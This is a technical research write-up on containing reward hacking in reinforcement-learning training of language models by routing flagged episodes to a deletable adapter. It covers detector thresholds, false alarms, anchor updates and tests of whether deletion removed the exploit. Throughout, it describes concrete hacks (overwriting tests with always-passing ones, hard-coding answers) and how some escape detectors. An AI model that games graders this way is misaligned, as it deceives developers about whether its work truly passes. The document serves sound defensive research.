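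Real false alarms also cluster on particular kinds of work. If a detector looks for changed test files, its false alarms will mostly fall on ordinary work on tests. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 honest episodes include legitimate test edits, and 240 of the 248 false alarms fall on them. The retained adapter then learns from only 60 of those 300 episodes. The model could lose most of what it would have learned about writing tests while its average score barely changes.

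In their reward hacking experiments, Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks the detector missed, but not how many honest episodes it flagged. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in an experiment with English and Spanish stories. They chose what share of the stories in each language to flag, and kept a trusted tenth of the English stories for training with the quarantine off. For most combinations of errors, the routed model was worse at English than a model trained on filtered data. The gap narrowed as the detector became less accurate.

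False alarms may still harm a quarantine. Shilov and colleagues report only the difference between the two methods, and every false alarm also removes a story from the filtered model's training data, so the gap could narrow because filtering got worse. The false alarms were also random English stories, so the experiment can't show what happens when they are concentrated in one skill.

### Setting the detector's threshold

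Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to flag an episode. The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *q* be the probability that an episode with a given score is a hack, *M* the harm from missing a hack, and *F* the harm from flagging an honest episode. Flagging is worthwhile when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or equivalently *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

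If missing a hack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should flag any episode with more than about a 5% chance of being a hack. A precision of 20% can then be acceptable. As a group, the 308 flags in the table are worthwhile if a missed hack does more than about four times the harm of a false alarm (248 ÷ 60).

The same score means different things at different stages of training. Suppose hacks receive a certain score *k* times as often as honest episodes do. The rule then becomes

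*k* > (*F* / *M*) × (honest episodes / hacks)

When *M* is 20 times *F*, *k* must exceed about 5 if 1% of episodes are hacks, but only 0.2 if 20% are. A fixed cut-off will be too loose at the start of the run or too strict later. The developer can periodically re-estimate the share of hacks by having people read a random sample of episodes.

Absorption reduces the harm from both missed hacks and false alarms. If the quarantine absorbs nine-tenths of what the model learns from a missed hack, *M* falls from 20 to 2. If it would also absorb half of what the model learns from an honest episode even without a flag, a false alarm loses only the other half, and *F* falls from 1 to 0.5. The threshold on *q* rises from 5% to 20%, so a quarantine that absorbs well can flag fewer episodes than a filter.

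However, the formula leaves out the head start that the first few flagged hacks give the quarantine. They supply the features that make later absorption possible, so flagging one of them prevents more harm than that hack would have done by itself. This is a reason to use a looser threshold in the opening steps, but precision is also lowest then. A second detector that rechecks the flagged episodes would ease this conflict.

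A developer can estimate *F* much as they test for missing labels. They train two copies of the model, flag an extra 5% of the honest episodes in one, and compare the two scores after deleting the quarantine from both. The extra flags should fall on the kinds of episode that the detector tends to get wrong.

### Correct programs that also overwrite the tests

Some episodes contain both a hack and an honest solution, so the developer has to decide whether flagging them counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues trained models on LeetCode problems and discarded every hack, using true labels instead of a detector. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

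The cause was their definition of a hack, which counted an episode only if the model both overwrote the test function and gave a wrong solution. Episodes in which the model overwrote it stayed in the training data if the solution was right, or if it failed the model's own replacement test. In one run that they show in detail, these two kinds of episode came to make up most of the data left after filtering. The model kept practising the overwriting without penalty.

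A quarantine with the same labels would have the same problem, because both adapters would learn from a correct program with an overwritten test. If the detector flags every overwritten test, only the quarantine learns from the programming in those episodes. Flagging them all is safer when the model also solves plenty of problems without touching the tests. If it overwrites them nearly every time, the retained adapter has few honest solutions to learn from.

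The small environments with intensifiers were designed to have this property. "Actually yellow" is both a hack and a correct answer about the colour of bananas. Once the model says "actually" in most of its answers about colour, most of what it learns about colours goes into the quarantined parameters.

It may be possible to divide such an episode. Cloud and colleagues routed their language models' training data word by word, so the same text could update different parameters at different points. A developer could send the gradient from the overwritten test function to the quarantine and let the rest of the program update both adapters. This makes sense only if the program passes the original tests, because otherwise training would reinforce a wrong program for a reward that the hack had earned. Cloud and colleagues warn that some problems may require routing decisions that depend on the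 whole text. Ward and colleagues route only whole episodes.

### Skills that use the same features as hacks

Some honest skill would end up in the quarantine even with a perfect detector, because unflagged honest episodes update both adapters. Absorption depends on which features are useful for an episode, and the same feature can help with both hacks and honest work.

A model has to read the tests to find out which one to rewrite, but an honest programmer also reads them, for example to see what the program must do with an empty list. In the earlier example, the quarantine responded strongly to an opportunity to hack (*u* = 2) and the retained adapter hardly at all (*u* = 0.1), so a new hack that relied on this response went to the quarantine by about 400 to 1 at first. If the response is really to the presence of a test file, the same calculation applies to an honest skill that relies on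 it, and the developer deletes that skill along with the hack.

When Ward and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on prompts unlike those in training, they found signs that deleting the quarantine also removed honest coding skill. In the four prompt formats where the quarantine had almost no effect on hacking, deleting it still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. But in the format closest to training, the model scored slightly higher after the deletion.

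In a larger comparison, the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues converted each model's final loss into the training compute that an ordinary model would need to match it. In the table, 38% means that an ordinary model would need 38% less compute to reach the same loss, and a negative number means that it would need more.

| | Biology articles filtered out | Biology and neighbouring subjects filtered out | Quarantine |
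|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |

The first and last columns are comparable because in both, the remaining parameters learned nothing from the labeled biology articles and the model trained on the medicine and chemistry articles. The 7% is roughly the effect of not studying biology, since some biology helps with medicine. The quarantine's 38% is much higher. Part of the difference comes from its weaker general performance, which accounts for a gap of 15 percentage points in the top row. We would expect the rest if the quarantine had absorbed medicine along with biology.

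Cloud and colleagues call capabilities like these *entangled* and accept that removing one may unavoidably harm the other. They claim only that routing could make the trade-off more favourable than filtering does. For hacking, the unavoidable loss of coding skill should be small, because good programmers don't need to replace their own tests. The rest of the loss depends on where training stores the features that hacking and honest coding share.

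The number of kinds of content in quarantine may matter less than the amount of data. Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted story topics from 4 to 20, with a separate removable module for each, while keeping the restricted share of the text at 20%. The model's score on ordinary stories stayed at about 0.88. This is mildly encouraging for a developer with many kinds of hack, although they would probably put them all in one quarantine rather than give each its own.

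### When every attempt is a hack

An honest skill that the model never practises can't end up in either adapter. In the harder version of Ward and colleagues' sorting task, where the lists had 4 to 11 numbers, the model never practised sorting. It copied every list, although copying earned a bonus on only some of the prompts.

In the original version, the prompts that didn't reward copying ended with an instruction about how to format the answer, so the model could learn to copy on one kind of prompt and sort on the other. In the harder version, the researchers removed the instruction, and the only remaining clue was that the largest number came first in the lists where copying earned no bonus.

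The task reward is the share of numbers in the right position. The bonus for copying is the share of the list that the model copied, minus the share that a perfect sorter would have left in place anyway. If the environment simply adds the two, the rewards for two lists of five numbers are as follows:

| Answer | Reward for 2 8 5 1 9 (copying pays) | Reward for 9 2 1 5 8 (copying doesn't pay) |
|---|---|---|
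| The list copied | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The list sorted perfectly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sorted, but with the last two numbers swapped | 0.6 at most | 0.6 |

Copying is easy, and on half of the prompts it earns as much as perfect sorting. A model that treats all prompts alike would earn an average reward of about 0.56 by copying lists of these lengths. Sorting honestly earns more only once the model puts more than 56% of the numbers in the right place, and a 135-million-parameter model doesn't start out that good.

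A penalty did slightly better than GRAFT here because it made sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts. Ward and colleagues note that a strong enough change to the reward, such as removing all reward for copying, would solve the problem, but this requires a better detector. The anchor updates may have failed for a similar reason. In the other small environments, these updates used the same prompts with a penalty for flagged hacks. If they did so here, a copy with commas between the numbers would have escaped the detector and kept its reward.

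Crowding out sets in rather suddenly. The retained adapter learns from a group of attempts only if the unflagged ones include both a success and a failure to compare it with. Suppose that the detector flags all hacks, that the model makes 16 independent attempts at each problem, and that 60% of its honest attempts succeed:

| Share of attempts that are hacks | Groups with an honest success and an honest failure |
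|---|---|
| 38% | 99% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The first row corresponds to the peak in the arithmetic game. A developer can tolerate a lot of hacking in the full model, but should intervene before hacks dominate nearly every group.

Including some prompts where the model is told that it can't cheat is a good safeguard against losing honest skill. In the variant of the arithmetic game where only half of the prompts allowed hacks, the other half stated that only the model's expression counted and that changes to the test file would have no effect. Even a model that hacked whenever possible could practise arithmetic on these prompts. All the methods Ward and colleagues compared reached about the same score on the honest task in this variant.

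### What happens without anchor updates

Anchor updates are the main remedy when honest coding skill ends up in the quarantined parameters. They let the retained adapter relearn whatever the deployed configuration lacks.

They made no significant difference in the arithmetic game, where the deployed configuration solved 79.2% of the problems with them and 77.8% without. The standard errors are 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero or as large as three or four points.

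In the six small environments, by contrast, the deployed configuration's task performance without anchor updates fell to nearly zero in two and below the untrained model's in another. Losing everything the model had learned would only have returned it to its starting score, so the retained adapter must have made the model worse.

Deleting the quarantine can reduce honest coding skill because ordinary training depends only on the sum of the two adapters. Suppose the right answer needs its score raised by 4. The quarantine could supply +6 and the retained adapter −2, giving the full model the +4 it needs. After deletion, only the −2 remains, so the model does worse than before training. An anchor update would expose the problem immediately because it runs the retained adapter alone.

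Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would also have become essential in the arithmetic game if training had lasted longer. That run lasted 200 steps, while those in the small environments lasted between 500 and 2,000. The models also differed greatly in size, so training length may not fully explain the difference.

Researchers have used very different amounts of this kind of training:

| Experiment | Training with the quarantine off |
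|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, arithmetic game | 6% of episodes |
| Ward and colleagues, six small environments | 20% of episodes |
| Ward and colleagues, terminal tasks | 1% of unlabeled transcripts |
| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish | 25% of the English stories |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 10% of the other articles |
| Roland and colleagues, children's stories | 50% of batches of ordinary stories |
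| Roland and colleagues, four restricted subjects | 80% of batches of general text |

Roland and colleagues switched on a random module in the remaining general batches so that the core would also work when a module was present. Doing this too often made the model worse at both general and specialised text. In the children's stories experiment, the model scored 0.94 on ordinary stories after deletion, while the filtered model scored 0.96. The core's MLPs were about 9% narrower than the filtered model's, which could account for some of that gap.

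A rough calculation gives the number of anchors needed to offset false alarms. Suppose the detector flags a share *f* of honest episodes and the developer adds *a* anchor episodes for each ordinary one. The retained adapter then learns honest skill with an average weight of 1 − *f* + *a*, and the quarantine learns it with a weight of 1 + *f*. The retained adapter gets the larger weight if *a* exceeds 2*f*. In the arithmetic run, *a* was 64/1,024, or about 6%, which would offset false alarms on about 3% of honest episodes. This assumes that the anchors teach the same skill as the target problems, which they didn't in that run.

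Fine-tuning can also repair the model after the deletion. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the virology region from their larger model, its loss on ordinary web text rose by 1.9, and 32 steps of fine-tuning on such text undid nearly all of the increase. A model can't relearn the contents of the web in 32 steps, so most of the knowledge must have survived the deletion in a form the model couldn't use immediately. For a coding model, the safest repair data would be a fixed set of verified solutions, because reinforcement learning at this stage could teach the model to hack again, with no quarantine left to contain it.

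### Choosing an anchor environment

An anchor environment should leave no way to cheat and should exercise the skills that the quarantine is most likely to absorb. If false alarms cluster on test files, some anchor problems should require the model to read or write tests, with a grader that the model can't access. The problems should also be moderately difficult, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

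The anchor prompts can come from the target environment itself with the loophole closed, so that the grader takes only the model's program and runs it against original copies of the tests. This gives the closest match in skills. But if the prompt mentions that the tests are protected, as it did in the arithmetic game with two kinds of prompt, the model could learn to behave well only when it sees that sentence, so the anchor prompts should look as much like the others as possible.

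Anchors from another environment can still be useful. Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems as anchors for the arithmetic game, and training on those problems alone taught the model little arithmetic. So most of the gain in arithmetic must have come from the unlabeled arithmetic episodes, and it survived the deletion. In one experiment in the small environments, the anchors were unhackable versions of the same prompts, and training on them alone often gave better task performance than GRAFT. GRAFT needed fewer anchor episodes, which would matter only if safe problems were scarce. Developers should always include a run on the anchors alone, because if it does as well as the quarantined run, they can leave out the hackable environment.

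Hacks in the anchor episodes go straight into the deployed configuration and can displace honest solutions there. Reviewers can feasibly check the anchor problems because there are few of them. The arithmetic run used four per step for 200 steps, so there were at most 800 to inspect. Reviewers should also read some of the model's anchor episodes during training. If they find no hacks in a random sample of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. Even a rate that low can grow, so they would need to repeat the check.

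The arithmetic game suggests that a developer who can't find safe anchors might do without them in a short run. But the developer would need to test the model often with the quarantine deleted, as it would be deployed, because its score in that form can collapse while the full model's score keeps rising.

### Three scores to report

A single score after deletion doesn't show how much honest skill the method cost. Researchers should report the honest task score before training, after training with the quarantine still on, and after deletion. All three should come from problems on which hacking is impossible. These invented scores show what different failures would look like:

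| | Before training | Quarantine on | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little skill lost | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Skill stored in the quarantine | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Retained adapter dependent on the quarantine | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Honest attempts crowded out | 60% | 61% | 61% |

The share of new skill that survives is the gain measured after deletion divided by the gain measured before it. In the second row, that is 5 of 20 points, or 25%. In the last row it is 100%, although the model learned almost nothing. To detect crowding out, researchers also need the score of a model trained in the same environment without the loophole.

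The score with the quarantine on can be misleadingly low. A model with a strong tendency to hack may try to cheat on a problem where cheating is impossible, and fail. Deleting the quarantine then raises the score, even if it also removes some honest skill. Counting failed attempts to hack separately would show how often this happens.

Researchers can also train two adapters without routing and delete one to find out whether the labels or the two-adapter design caused a loss of skill. False alarms have no effect in this control because nothing is routed. In the arithmetic game, the control kept as much task performance as GRAFT did, so routing caused no measurable loss of skill there. If GRAFT kept much less than the control in another environment, the first thing to check would be the detector's flags, starting with those on honest episodes that edit test files.

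## Testing whether deletion removed the exploit

Seeing few flagged episodes after deleting the quarantined parameters isn't enough to conclude that the hacks are gone, because the detector may miss the ones that remain, or the deletion may have damaged the model so badly that it can't cheat competently.

### Disposition and capability

A model can lack the *disposition* to hack, meaning that it doesn't hack in ordinary use, and still have the *capability*, meaning that it can hack when it tries. Developers quarantine reward hacks to remove the disposition. The capability is partly unavoidable, since any model that can write a test function can write one that always passes. It can also be useful, for instance to help a programmer find a grader's weak points. With dangerous biology, developers want to remove the capability itself, because a malicious user could exploit it even if the model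 had no disposition to cause harm.

This order puts the most basic checks first:

| Test | Pass | Failure | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade independently of the detector | Few hacks of any kind | Many hacks that the detector missed | Disposition |
| 2. Run each adapter separately | Hacking needs the quarantine | The retained adapter hacks alone | Disposition |
| 3. Compare with the model before training | No kind of hack is more common | Some kind is more common | Disposition |
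| 4. Try other coding tasks | Deletion returns hacking to its original rate | Hacking stays above that rate | Disposition |
| 5. Ask for hacks | No more hacking than from the original model | More hacking than from the original model | Both |
| 6. Retrain on a few hacks | Hacks return no faster than in a model trained without the loophole | Hacks return faster | Capability and hidden traces of the disposition |

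### 1. Grade independently of the detector

The first test requires *ground truth*, a record of which answers were hacks, whether or not the detector flagged them. In the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues kept a copy of the test function that the model couldn't edit. They counted an answer as legitimate only if it passed both this copy and the test the model returned. For ordinary programming tasks, a developer can run each program against hidden tests and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

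A developer who skips this step can choose the wrong model, like the penalised one that came first in the ranking of the arithmetic runs although it hacked in 28% of its episodes. Undetected hacks improve the ranking score, training reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacking, because they count as successes. Suppose one model solves 78% of the problems honestly and hacks detectably in 1% of its episodes. Its score is 0.79 − 0.02 = 0.77. Another solves 65% honestly and hacks in 28%, always in ways that the detector misses. Its score is 0.93, so the developer would release the model that cheats more and solves less. (These two models are invented.)

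A language-model judge can stand in for ground truth only if somebody has checked it. For the terminal tasks, Ward and colleagues calibrated their judge on 19 known hacks and 150 labeled transcripts, and counted a hack when the judge's score reached 0.8 out of 1. With only 19 known hacks, even a judge that caught them all might miss up to about 15% of similar ones, and testing on known hacks doesn't measure how well the judge recognises new kinds.

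### 2. Run each adapter separately

The developer next gives the same problems to the model with both adapters on, with only the retained adapter on, and with only the quarantine on. The pattern of hack rates helps to locate the behaviour:

| Both adapters | Retained only | Quarantine only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The quarantine holds the hack |
| High | High | High | The hack leaked |
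| High | Low | Low | The hack needs both adapters |
| Low | Low | Low | The model never learned to hack |

The third pattern looks like a success after deletion, but the retained adapter may still hold half of the hack, and later training could supply the rest. In the fourth, there was no hack for the quarantine to contain, so the low rate is not evidence that the quarantine works.

Ward and colleagues found the first pattern in the arithmetic game. By the end of training, the hacking was entirely confined to the quarantine.

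Deleting half of what a model has learned may reduce hacking even without routing, so a low hack rate with the retained adapter alone doesn't prove that routing caused the improvement. The control is again the model with two adapters and no routing. In the arithmetic game, its hack rate was still about 22% after the researchers deleted one adapter. Its two adapters have the same role, so it shouldn't matter much which one they delete. On the terminal tasks, they deleted each in turn and averaged the results.

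A finer version of this test is to reduce the quarantine's output gradually. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of one of their removable modules by a number between zero and one. As they raised the number, the model's knowledge of the restricted subject returned to the level of an ordinary model, while its general performance stayed the same. If a hack rate rises similarly while honest performance stays the same, the quarantine is probably causing the hack. A hack rate that is low only at zero, where the model's code also fails, suggests that deletion damaged the model instead.

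The developer should run these tests on the exact file that will go to users. A mistake in merging the adapters could leave the quarantine partly active, and tests on the training version of the model would not reveal it.

### 3. Compare with the rate before training

Deletion removes only what the quarantined parameters added, so it should be tested by whether the hack rate returns to its level before training, rather than to zero. Any hacking that remains at that level needs another remedy.

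The choice of earlier model matters. In the arithmetic game, the starting rate of 4.7% already included the effect of fine-tuning on some hacks. A developer in this position should also test the model from before the fine-tuning to find out how much of the remaining hacking came from that stage.

The comparison should cover each kind of hack separately, since a fall in one can hide a rise in another when only the total is reported. On LeetCode problems, hard-coding fell from 8.8% before training to 7.6% in the deployed configuration, and replacing the tests with different ones fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. Deleting tests rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, though an increase this small may be due to chance.

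Small differences take many attempts to detect. A developer needs about 500 independent attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting GRAFT's fall from 4.7% to 1.6% in the arithmetic game, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the fall in the total hack rate on LeetCode, from 11.5% to 9.9%, would take about 5,800 from each.

### 4. Try other coding tasks

A model can behave well in its training environment and still hack elsewhere, so Ward and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter models on LeetCode and on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They put both sets of problems into the arithmetic game's two-file format and collected eight answers per problem. In the next table, the HumanEval score is the share of solutions that pass every test, and the LeetCode score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

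| Model | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval score | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
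| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| LeetCode anchors only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

(The hack rates in the last six rows are sums over the separate kinds of hack that Ward and colleagues list.)

GRAFT passes this test on both HumanEval and LeetCode. Hacking rose while the quarantine was on and returned to roughly its original rate after deletion, and average task scores rose slightly. On HumanEval, the full model mostly used the always-passing tests it had learned in training. On LeetCode, it mostly hard-coded answers, a hack it had never practised, and deletion removed that too. Hacking rates before deletion varied widely across the eight GRAFT runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points on HumanEval, so hacking probably carried over much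 more in some runs than in others.

The penalised model's results show why the independent grader is needed here too. On LeetCode, the model hard-coded 28.8% of its answers and replaced the tests in another 9.6%, but it wrote an always-passing test in only 0.4%. The original detection rule would have missed almost all of these hacks on the new problems.

The LeetCode result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the anchor updates had trained the deployed configuration on honest LeetCode solutions. A model trained only on these anchors hacked slightly less and scored far higher. HumanEval is a fairer test of behaviour on unfamiliar problems, but the anchor-only model had the lowest hack rate and the highest score there too.

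In one of the five less familiar prompt formats that Ward and colleagues tried, the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them. The full model still hard-coded its answers, and its hack rate was 40.6%, up from 12.3% before training. In the other four formats, the full model showed little extra hacking to remove, so a low hack rate after deletion is not evidence that deletion removed the exploit. Deletion also lowered task performance in those formats by 3 to 7 points. Before concluding that deletion worked on a new task, a developer should check that the full model hacks on that task.

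### 5. Ask the model to hack

This test gives the deployed configuration and the original model the same prompt, which says in general terms that the model may, or should, satisfy the grader without doing the task. Several wordings, from mild permission to a direct request, are better than one. If the deployed configuration hacks more than the original model, some of the disposition to hack survived deletion but did not show under ordinary prompts.

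A model that never hacks on request may be unable or unwilling to hack. Transcripts help to distinguish the two, because a model that lacks only the capability would try and fail. The GRAFT model's transcripts from the terminal tasks contain no failed hacks, which suggests that it lacks the disposition. To test the capability directly, a developer could ask the model to explain, as an exercise, how someone might fool a particular grader. If the model explains this well but doesn't do it, it has kept the capability.

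Some prompts may bring back unwanted behaviour without asking for it, because they resemble the training data. The LessWrong post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes experiments in which removable adapters left substantially fewer of these "surprising backdoors" than inoculation prompting did. Some may still remain, so some of the test prompts should reuse the wording, file names and layout of the training environment.

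### 6. Retrain briefly on hacks

The final test is to train a copy of the deployed model on a few hacks and measure how quickly hacking returns. It can expose leakage that doesn't yet affect the model's behaviour.

The earlier example shows how two models with similar hack rates can differ in how quickly they learn to hack. In that example, *u* is an adapter's response to an opportunity to hack, and *v* is the resulting push towards hacking. Suppose two deployed models differ only in their retained adapters. In the first, *u* and *v* are both 0.1, and the model hacks 1.8% of the time. In the second, the response to opportunities has leaked, so *u* is 2 and *v* is still 0.1, and the model hacks 2.2% of the time. Distinguishing them by hack rate would take tens of thousands of attempts. But if both train on hacks with plain gradient descent, the second reaches a 50% hack rate about four times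 as fast.

#### Relearning biology and virology

Most evidence on relearning comes from experiments on removing knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the quarantined model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, while the model treated with RMU needed 13 million. Since 92 million tokens is about two-thirds of the biology in the original dataset, the quarantined model had to relearn much of the subject.

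The quarantined model at first relearned biology faster than a filtered model with equal general knowledge, then at the same pace. Shilov and colleagues suggest that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Roland and colleagues use a fixed amount of retraining to test whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. For each restricted subject, they fine-tune a copy of the model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For their 800-million-parameter model, this was about 1.3% of the original text on the subject. They train for up to 200 passes and keep the best result on separate text. The quarantined model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models did, while retraining mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method.

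They give exact figures for a smaller version with children's stories, in which they retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences per topic. The scores are again the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss:

| Method | Score on removed topics | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Quarantine modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

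The filtered model had never seen the removed topics, but its score still rose by 0.09. Some recovery is therefore normal, and only a larger recovery than the filtered model's suggests that knowledge survived.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises this work, describes getting around the protection as relatively more difficult and expensive in larger models. Part of that trend arises because the test used the same size of retraining sample for every model, while the training data grew with the model. Based on the published dataset sizes, the sample was about 22% of the original text on a subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues point out this effect, and add that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

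#### Relearning hacks

Ward and colleagues report no relearning test for hacks, so nobody knows how quickly hacking would return in a GRAFT model. The biology and virology results are a poor guide because those experiments tested whether a capability was gone. A model that has lost only the disposition to hack may need very few examples to regain it.

Fast relearning alone therefore doesn't show that deletion failed. The right comparison is with a model trained for the same length of time in the same environment but with the loophole closed, so that it couldn't learn the hack there. The developer trains both models on the same small set of hacks and measures their hack rates after, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples. If the two curves match, the retained adapter has no detectable trace of the hack. If the quarantined model relearns faster, the adapter probably contains part of it.

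The set should include kinds of hack that the detector missed in training, since those are most likely to have leaked. A second version of the test could put both models back into the exploitable environment and count the reinforcement-learning steps until hacking takes over. This more closely resembles a developer later training the released model on another flawed task.

### Damage that looks like forgetting

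Researchers who remove knowledge from a model usually test the removal by measuring the model's loss, but a damaged model can have a high loss and still retain the knowledge. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If deletion makes the model assign almost no probability to any Spanish word, its loss on Spanish can be worse than that of random guessing, even if it still ranks the correct Spanish word above other Spanish words.

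*Loss calibration* corrects for this. Shilov and colleagues add one adjustable number to the model's score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They freeze everything else and train these numbers on both Spanish and English, weighting the loss on English 100 times as heavily so that repairing the model's Spanish doesn't harm its English. Each number is the same in every context, so training it can make a token more common overall but can't teach the model where the token belongs.

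An invented example shows the difference. A model predicts the next word from three options, two Spanish and one English, and the correct word is Spanish. An undamaged model gives the correct word a score of 5 and the others 0, for a loss of 0.01. Suppose deletion lowers both Spanish scores by 12 in each of two models, but in the second it also erases the correct word's advantage of 5 over the other Spanish word.

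| | Loss after deletion | Loss after adding 12 to both Spanish scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish suppressed, knowledge intact | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Spanish suppressed, knowledge gone | 12.0 | 1.1 |

Before calibration, both models seem to have lost their ability in Spanish, but afterwards only the second still does. Shilov and colleagues calibrate the filtered models in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair.

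An average loss can also mislead because it hides how an increase is spread across tokens. A rise of 0.5 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss on one token in 20 rose by 10 and the rest didn't change. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the losses of individual biology tokens after calibration. The whole distribution had shifted upwards, and there was no group of extreme values that could explain the average.

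Hack rates come from sampled answers, so calibration doesn't apply to them directly, but damage from deletion can still distort them, because a model that can no longer write working code will rarely produce a successful hack. Its honest score would also fall sharply, so researchers should always report the hack rate and honest score together. If both are low, a developer can briefly train a copy of the model on verified honest solutions. If hacking returns along with the working code, deletion had only hidden the exploit.

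### How many clean attempts are enough

A test that finds no hacks puts an upper bound on the hack rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no hacks in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/*n*, or about 3% for 99 attempts.

| Hack rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
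|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 hacks in a million tasks. If the test produces one hack, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts in total to keep the upper bound on the hack rate at 0.1%.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at new ones. With four clean attempts at each of 99 tasks, the bound would fall to about 0.8% if all 396 attempts were independent, but would stay at 3% if the four attempts at a task always had the same outcome. Ward and colleagues allowed for this in the terminal tasks they ran four times by averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the error from the 99 averages.

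The bound also applies only to the model the developer tested, on tasks like those in the test. A training run with a different random seed may leak more.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the grader detects every hack. If it detects only 60% of them, 99 attempts without a flagged hack are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 5,000 attempts instead of 3,000. If the grader never detects a particular kind of hack, attempts without a flagged hack can't put an upper limit on how often the model uses it, however many are run.
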